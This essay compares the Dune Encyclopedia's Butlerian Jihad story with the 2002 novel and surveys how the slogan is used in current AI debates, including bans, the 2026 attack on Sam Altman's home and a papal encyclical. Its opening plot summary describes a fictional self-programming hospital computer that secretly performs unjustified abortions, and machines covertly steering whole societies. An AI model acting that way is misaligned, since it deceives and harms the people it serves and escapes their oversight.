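In the version summarised by the Neo Encyclopedia Wiki, Jehanne Butler is a priestess on the planet Komos whose Bene Gesserit training lets her sense the health of the child she is carrying. She wakes from an anaesthetic to hear that the child was malformed and that the hospital aborted it, but she knows that it was not malformed. Dune Wiki's *Sarah Butler*, an article on the lost child, adds that Jehanne uses her husband's official permissions to search the records. She discovers that the hospital's director, the first self-programming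 computer on Komos, has secretly been carrying out a policy of unjustified abortions. Further inquiries show that such machines have been controlling societies for centuries and altering the emotional and intellectual character of whole populations.

The abortion leads to the Jihad, but the Jihad starts only after Urania, the chief priestess, questions a computer engineer named Demlen, who is proud of the machines and contemptuous of her goddess. When he turns to spit on a sacred image, she kills him with a ceremonial knife. The next day the priestesses begin to preach a jihad against thinking machines and everyone who worships them. Jehanne opposes the war because she foresees its horrors, but then leads it for twenty years. She tries to limit the deaths on both sides, and nobody shows the same restraint after she dies.

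In both this story and the 2002 novel, a machine kills the child of a woman called Butler, and her loss helps to launch a religious war. But in the novel, Erasmus kills Manion in front of his mother, Serena, who is already a slave in an openly tyrannical empire. Jehanne loses her child in a hospital that people trust, and has to investigate before she knows there is an enemy. The first person to die in her Jihad is Demlen, a human who admires machines. Jehanne's story is much closer to Frank Herbert's theme of people handing over their judgment, and it gives the rebels human opponents, whom Herbert never identified.

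Even so, *The Dune Encyclopedia* does not support the strict form of the charge against the later authors. Its hospital computer programs itself and hides what it is doing, so a machine that harms people on its own initiative was part of the story eighteen years before Omnius. The *Encyclopedia* also departs from Frank Herbert in at least one detail, because it makes Jehanne a Bene Gesserit before the revolt, whereas the glossary of *Dune* places the school's founding after it. The 2002 trilogy, in which the Jihad gives rise to the Bene Gesserit, is more faithful on this point.

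Frank Herbert was not officially involved in *The Dune Encyclopedia*, but he read McNelly long parts of *God Emperor of Dune* before publication. According to Touponce, he also asked what the entries would say about later periods so that he could plan further novels. In his foreword he gives the book his "delighted approval" but reserves his position on matters he had yet to explore. This approval does not make the contents canon. A commenter under *Out of Print for Decades, the Dune Encyclopedia Surfaces Online* (2010), who dismisses Brian Herbert and Anderson as "two hacks", agrees that Frank Herbert never considered it canon.

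Brian Herbert and Anderson rejected *The Dune Encyclopedia* altogether. A letter on their website, which also carried McNelly's name, assigned the book to "an alternate 'Dune universe'" and said that Frank Herbert had not referred to it when writing his novels. That claim is hard to reconcile with Touponce's account of Frank Herbert's planning. The letter also said that Brian Herbert and Anderson did not use the book, so by their account the likeness between Jehanne and Serena is a coincidence.

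## What do people mean when they invoke a "Butlerian jihad" in debates about AI?

People who call for a "Butlerian jihad" today usually want to ban AI, restrict it or refuse to use it, and few of them mean a real war. They disagree about which machines are objectionable and why. They mostly quote Frank Herbert's novels, especially the commandment, but the idea of humanity fighting a hostile AI to survive comes more from the 2002 novel. Many writers combine the two. An essay in the magazine Plough credits Frank Herbert with foreseeing that machines "will try to eat us all" and describes the Jihad as a war against machines that set out to replace humanity. That description matches Omnius, the AI in the 2002 novel, far better than it matches anything Reverend Mother Mohiam tells Paul in Dune.

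### A moral ban

In June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a moral case for banning AI research in an essay called *We Need a Butlerian Jihad against AI*. Its subtitle proposes treating such research "like human-animal hybrids", which many people would consider wrong to create whatever the benefits. Hoel argues against strong AI, roughly a machine with the general abilities of a human mind. He thought GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, fell short of this but might be getting close.

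Hoel argues that strong AI "is immoral in and of itself", partly because its owners could do little with it except keep "robotic slaves". He also calls it an abomination, and contrasts it with a being that evolved. He does not base his case on forecasts, and thinks there is as good an argument that AI will lead to great hospitals and endless leisure as that robots will hunt people to death.

This is close to Frank Herbert's version, in which making devices in the image of the mind was enough to start the Jihad. Hoel's argument does not depend on AI becoming a tyrant like Omnius. On his view, creating a strong AI would be wrong even if it obeyed every order, and its obedience might make the charge of slavery more serious.

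Some of Hoel's readers rejected the moral premise. One asked why it should be immoral to own a machine and suspected "crypto-christianity". Another pointed out that a machine might be intelligent without being conscious. If it feels nothing, it is hard to say who is wronged. *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"*, a reply to Hoel, accepts that people should not create abominations but objects that nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious. Hoel could answer that this ignorance is a reason to stop early.

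The practical objection is that nobody could enforce the ban. One reader of Hoel's essay argued that work on self-driving cars and language models improves the building blocks of strong AI, and that once everyone has them, assembling them will be too easy and too profitable to prevent. Even one breach would be too many. The same reader noted that people in the Dune books adopted their rule only after a long war had made the danger real. A more sympathetic reader answered the common worry about lost benefits by saying that humanity can wait because the benefits will still be available in a hundred or a thousand years, but that would be too late for people who are ill now.

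The enforcement objection is serious, and the comparison with hybrids does little to answer it, because hybrids would be far less profitable than AI. The Imperium avoids this problem by shunning ordinary computers too, so the building blocks of AI never accumulate. A taboo that broad may be easier to maintain for ten thousand years than a rule with a technical threshold, but it would also forbid most of modern life.

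### Resistance to automated judgement

Virgil Kurkjian's *Leto among the Machines* (2018), an online essay discussed in Adamas Nemesis' *Nemesis Among the Machines*, tries to explain why the Imperium would give up even simple computers. Its answer comes from the emperor Leto II, who complains that machines increase the number of things people do without thinking and adds, "there's the real danger". Kurkjian finds this a better explanation than fear of extinction, which is not a sufficient reason to give up devices like pocket calculators that cannot kill anyone.

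The argument depends on Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Suppose employers notice that people with a certain degree tend to do a job well, and begin to require the degree. Applicants now need it whether or not they learn anything from it, and colleges have a reason to make it easier to get. Eventually employers can tell little from it about who would be good at the job. The requirement also favours rich and well-connected applicants, who can get the degree most easily.

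Computers make the problem worse because they need something definite to measure. A program that forwards only applicants with a master's degree and two years' experience ignores everything else about them. Kurkjian concludes that simple machines are more dangerous in this respect than sophisticated ones because they rely on cruder signals, which people can exploit more easily. A clerk who applied the same rule rigidly would do the same harm, but most clerks make occasional exceptions.

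A good human interviewer can also adapt. If a company asks every programmer to write a test for whether two words are anagrams, candidates will soon memorise the answer, but an interviewer can think of a new question. Kurkjian would therefore automate a decision only when the measure is practically identical to what matters, or when mistakes do little harm, as with a height limit for a fairground ride, and would leave other decisions to gifted people with a personal sense of duty.

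Adamas Nemesis objects that what Kurkjian calls automation is closer to what most people call bureaucracy. The correction is fair, though it brings the essay closer to Frank Herbert, whose "machine-attitude" also applies to officials who prefer statistics to individuals. A more serious problem for Kurkjian's argument is that fixed rules protect people from those in power. A gifted official with no rules to follow can reward friends and punish enemies, which is one reason countries have constitutions. Kurkjian responds by citing James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers" could restrain a government. But Madison helped write the American constitution, and he thought written limits were useful even though they were not enough on their own.

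The essay also predates today's language models, which can read a whole application instead of checking two boxes. Kurkjian had already objected to machine learning in general, arguing that it automates the search for a signal but the programmer then can't see which signal it has found. Applicants may still learn what such a system rewards and write accordingly, so Goodhart's law still applies, but the claim that a computer can consider only crude measures is weaker than it was in 2018.

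Kurkjian's plot summary describes a war against strong AI that nearly wiped out humanity, but Frank Herbert never wrote such a war. Kurkjian's argument comes from Frank Herbert's characters and would be the same without the war.

### Political prohibition

In spring 2023, the American political magazine Compact published *We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I.*, which turned the slogan into a policy proposal. A recent open letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk, had called for a six-month moratorium on AI development. The essay argues that this is too little and proposes an indefinite ban, with advanced AI permanently excluded from many industries.

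Its main concern is employment. The essay observes that voters on the left and right had begun to reject globalisation in favour of secure jobs at home, and argues that protecting those jobs from foreign competition would be pointless if AI then eliminated them. The hope is that this threat will unite office and manual workers against the companies that stand to profit. The essay also predicts a cultural revival, with writers and artists returning to slow, independent work, much as the Mentats and other schools developed human abilities after the Jihad.

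National codes would specify what each industry may use, and politicians would find them hard to loosen. The basic rule is that the more general, generative and human-like an AI is, the less permissible it should be. An explicit aim would be to prevent artificial general intelligence, an AI able to replace human intelligence altogether. The essay would still allow existing data analysis, specialised AI in laboratories and factories, and enough military AI to keep up with rivals such as China. It calls this "a peaceful, pre-emptive reformation".

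The essay draws on Frank Herbert, quoting Leto II on the "machine-attitude" and the loss of "our sense of beauty", and its hostility to the firms behind AI recalls Mohiam's warning about men with machines. The ban it proposes is less strict than Herbert's commandment. The military exception is the weakest part, because a country that wants to match its rivals has to keep many of the researchers and much of the hardware needed to build a general AI. The essay expresses the hope that Washington and Beijing would confine themselves to specialised systems, as they have tried to limit nuclear weapons. It is also unclear whether the ban would be permanent, since a later passage says that it would "buy time" for a peaceful transition to minds beyond the human.

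Other people use "Butlerian jihad" to forecast a revolt against AI, which they do not necessarily want. They expect AI to replace people who work at a computer well before robots and new medicines improve everyday life. A few years of unemployment at 15 to 20 per cent could then bring mass protests, sabotage of data centres and violence against AI companies, whatever the technology might eventually have achieved. People who expect this often want AI introduced more slowly to avoid a revolt. Their scenario involves no hostile machines and is probably closest to Frank Herbert's 1968 newspaper piece, in which the public turns on computers because of how powerful people use them.

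The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, also calls for a prohibition, though it does not invoke the Dune books. It would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that development can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The commandment has no such conditions. Enough progress in safety research and a change in public opinion could meet the statement's conditions, whereas Hoel objects to creating such minds even if they are safe. The demand for control addresses the kind of danger that Omnius represents, but the ban would not cover the obedient computers that worry Mohiam.

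### Objections to the slogan

James Poulos, an editor at Blaze Media, rejects the Jihad as a model in *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, published in The Blaze. Readers of his book *Human Forever* (2021) had been asking him when a real jihad would begin, and some assumed that he supported it. He argues that over the past five hundred years, people in the West have repeatedly treated a conflict as so desperate that it justified any means, and that this led to mass slaughter and more powerful weapons. He sees the same temptation in proposals for airstrikes on data centres. As a Christian, he would prefer people to turn machines off freely, out of love for the humanity God gave them, and he doubts that a fictional holy war can offer any spiritual authority.

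Poulos attributes the whole story of the Jihad to Frank Herbert, and much of his summary does follow the appendix to *Dune*. But the detail he considers most important, that humanity "had to nuke its own home to beat its own machines", comes from the League's attack on Earth in the 2002 novel by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson. Frank Herbert describes no such attack, and in his appendix the commission that produces the Orange Catholic Bible meets on an island of Old Earth after the Jihad. Poulos's case against holy war does not depend on the bombing, since Frank Herbert's religious wars also killed billions.

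In *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, Charles McBryde (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people who use the slogan have misunderstood Frank Herbert. He reads the Jihad as a story about domination, "a war on technocracy, not technology". He cites Mohiam's remark that machines allowed other men to enslave people, but points out that she belongs to an order that benefits from a rigid feudal hierarchy. The commandment comes from that society's official scripture, so he thinks quoting it as a simple rule against AI ignores the context. He also takes Odrade's phrase "mob motivation" as a warning about the rebels.

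McBryde is right that the novels give little reason to expect that smashing computers will bring freedom. But he goes too far in saying that the tools were never the target, because Leto II and the glossary of *Dune* both include the machines themselves among the targets.

Liam Mullally's *The Prospect of Butlerian Jihad*, which Roughly Daily summarises, treats the phrase as a symptom of widespread unease about AI, surveillance and technology billionaires that has not yet become a coherent politics. Mullally credits modern Luddites with drawing attention to exploitation, but argues that rejecting technology wholesale relies on a romantic idea of a pure humanity that machines corrupt. He traces this idea to Samuel Butler's letter of 1863. The criticism applies more to Hoel's talk of abominations than to Compact's argument about jobs, which doesn't depend on human nature having a fixed essence.

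### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say that he had threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

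The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also lists several other felony charges against Moreno-Gama, who faces federal charges as well. He pleaded not guilty in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and had acted in a mental health crisis, according to the Associated Press (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she says prosecutors turned "a vandalism case into an attempted murder". At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The defence asked for more time, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

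Moreno-Gama's link to the Dune books is a username. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt found that he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat platform Discord, as The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports. His own writing was mostly about extinction. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) quote court documents in which he refers to "our impending extinction", and one of his blog posts describes a "Warrior" who is willing to kill for ideas. Humanity faces extinction in the 2002 novel, whereas Mohiam, in Frank Herbert's original, warns about dependence and enslavement. It is unclear from the username which version he had in mind, or whether either influenced him.

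Moreno-Gama used the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. By its account, he joined the server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none explicitly calling for violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him. Stop AI, a smaller group that favours direct action, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting there after hearing that it would.

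Weiss-Blatt nevertheless holds the movement partly responsible. She argues that apocalyptic warnings can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). She mentions a film in which Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, stresses to activists how soon extinction might come, although she accepts that Elmore never advocates violence. She also points to a lockdown at OpenAI's offices in November 2025, after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people there. Stop AI says it removed him that year.

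Elmore replies that PauseAI explicitly forbids violence and seeks "democratic change through democratic means". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, tells Goldman that people can easily confuse those who want a pause or regulation with those who want to destroy technology by force. He compares AI's opponents with the Luddites, the nineteenth-century English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. He thinks ignoring such concerns can push people towards extremism. PauseAI similarly warns that people with no peaceful outlet may act alone.

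The evidence on either side is thin. Moreno-Gama had access to peaceful groups and allegedly turned to violence anyway, which counts against the idea that a peaceful outlet is enough to prevent violence. But many people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone, and his mental state may explain more than anything he read. A warning of extinction could also be correct, and then the sensible question is how to give it responsibly.

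### The pope's encyclical

In late May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. Much of it concerns AI, and people on social media joked that he had declared the Butlerian Jihad. According to Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news outlet, they illustrated the joke with pictures of Timothée Chalamet as Paul in the recent *Dune* films, although Paul lives thousands of years after the Jihad. Fortune (2026) reports that the enthusiasm extended to non-Catholics and that the pope's call to "disarm" AI was popular.

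The pope's encyclical is much less drastic than the slogan implies, since it does not forbid the machines as Mohiam's scripture does. Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*, which reproduces a Vatican News summary, quotes it as saying that technology is neither "a force antagonistic to humanity" nor "inherently evil". The pope wants robust regulation and asks people to build "for the common good", which assumes they will keep building. He also argues that technology is not neutral, because the people who design, fund, govern and use it shape its character.
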